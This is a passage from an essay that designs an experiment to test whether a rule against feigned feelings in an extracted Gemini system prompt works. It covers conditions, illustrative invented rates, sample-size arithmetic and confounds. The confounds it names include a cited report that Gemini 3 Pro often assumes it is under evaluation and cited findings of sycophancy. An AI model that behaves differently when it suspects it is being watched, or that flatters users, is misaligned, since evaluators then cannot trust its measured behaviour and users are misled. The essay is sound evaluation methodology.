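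*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, by putting an invented user's age, job, personality and other details before each request. These details brought the models' responses closer to the user emotionally, while the effect on their independence of judgement depended on the role they were playing. The experiment changed the information about the user but not the assistant's persona. It is still relevant to the Gemini app, which may add a summary of the user to the prompt, because part of the app's warmth could come from that summary.

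### Testing a single line

An outsider could test the rule against feigning feelings today. The prompt that contains it probably belongs to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists a preview of that model for developers. The test would go like this:

1. Write a few hundred messages that might tempt a model to claim a feeling or an experience, such as "I'm back! Did you miss me?" or "Have you ever been to Lisbon?" Add ordinary requests for comparison.
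2. Send each message to the same model, in a new conversation each time, under three conditions: no system prompt, the full extracted prompt, and the full prompt without the rule.
3. Add a fourth condition in which a harmless sentence of similar length replaces the rule. This checks whether the length or layout of the prompt matters.
4. Shuffle the replies and remove anything that reveals the condition. Have at least two people mark whether each reply claims a real feeling or experience, with a rule agreed in advance for politeness such as "I'm glad that helped".
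5. Compare the rates.

The invented figures below show how to read the results. Each is the share of replies that claim a feeling or experience.

| No prompt | Full prompt | Prompt without the rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 4% | Training is enough, and the rule adds nothing measurable |
| 30% | 5% | 30% | The rule makes the difference |
| 30% | 5% | 5% | Another part of the prompt is enough without the rule |
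| 5% | 5% | 25% | The rest of the prompt encourages feigned feelings, and the rule prevents them |

The last row shows that comparing the model with and without its whole prompt can hide the effect of a single rule. The prompt's instructions to show empathy, use humour and match the user's energy would make the model more likely to say "I missed you too!", and the rule would make it less likely. These effects would cancel out, so both rates would be 5% and the rule would appear to do nothing.

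If the results looked like the third row, the obvious possible cause would be the instruction to be honest about being an AI, which appears with the rule in the extracted prompt and is similar in content. A further condition without either instruction would show whether one was substituting for the other.

The number of replies needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs roughly

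n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a rate of 30% from one of 10% requires about 59 replies per condition, and distinguishing 10% from 5% requires about 431. The formula assumes the replies are independent, so the 431 replies can't all be answers to the same question about Lisbon. Google also advises developers to use varied inputs when testing whether a persona holds.

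### What could spoil the test

The largest risk is that the app and the API run different models. Google may update one before the other or tune the app's version separately. Google also retires old models. A March 2026 copy of its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* carries a notice that Gemini 3 Pro Preview shut down on March 9, so nobody outside Google can now run this test on the model that had the original "thought partner" paragraph.

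Google could add text on its servers, even in the condition meant to have no prompt. A filter like the one the GDELT Project found could also remove some replies and make the rest look better than they should. Testers should therefore report errors and refusals separately, by condition.

The app may also choose between answers. In 2024, according to Manyika and Hsiao, it drafted several replies, checked them for safety, ranked those that passed by quality and showed the best. If the ranking favours warm replies, the app will be warmer than the API even with the same model and prompt. A test through the API would still show how the rule affects the model, but not how often app users see a feigned feeling.

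The extracted prompt is another weak point, since mkaramuk's hand copy may be incomplete. Position may also matter as much as wording, because Google warns that Gemini 3 may drop negative constraints that come too early in a complex prompt. The rule against feigning feelings is a negative constraint in the opening paragraph, so it could be a genuine Google instruction and still have little effect. A tester who moved it to the end might find an effect that the app's users never get.

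Settings need to match too. Google recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 for Gemini 3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro uses a high level of reasoning unless the developer changes it. Each reply should also come from a new conversation. Nguyen and Kyme (2026), in *Introducing mid-conversation instructions in the Gemini API*, announced on 3 December that developers can now change system instructions partway through a conversation. If the rule were deleted that way, however, the earlier replies would still be in the context window, and the model could carry on in the same style.

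The model may behave differently in a long conversation than in a single reply. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, found that some of Gemini 3 Flash's sycophancy scores shifted consistently after follow-up questions, while its tendency to side with the user morally barely changed. The results also support using human raters, because people and language models disagreed about whether two of the four kinds of sycophancy had increased or decreased in GPT-5 Mini.

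Finally, the model may behave differently because it thinks the conversation is a test. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro often assumes it is in an evaluation when it isn't. Hundreds of questions about whether it has feelings would look unusually suspicious. If each conversation contains only one message, mixing in requests for recipes and train times won't help, so each message has to sound like something a person would send. Testers could also check whether the summaries of the model's reasoning mention a test more often in one condition than in another.
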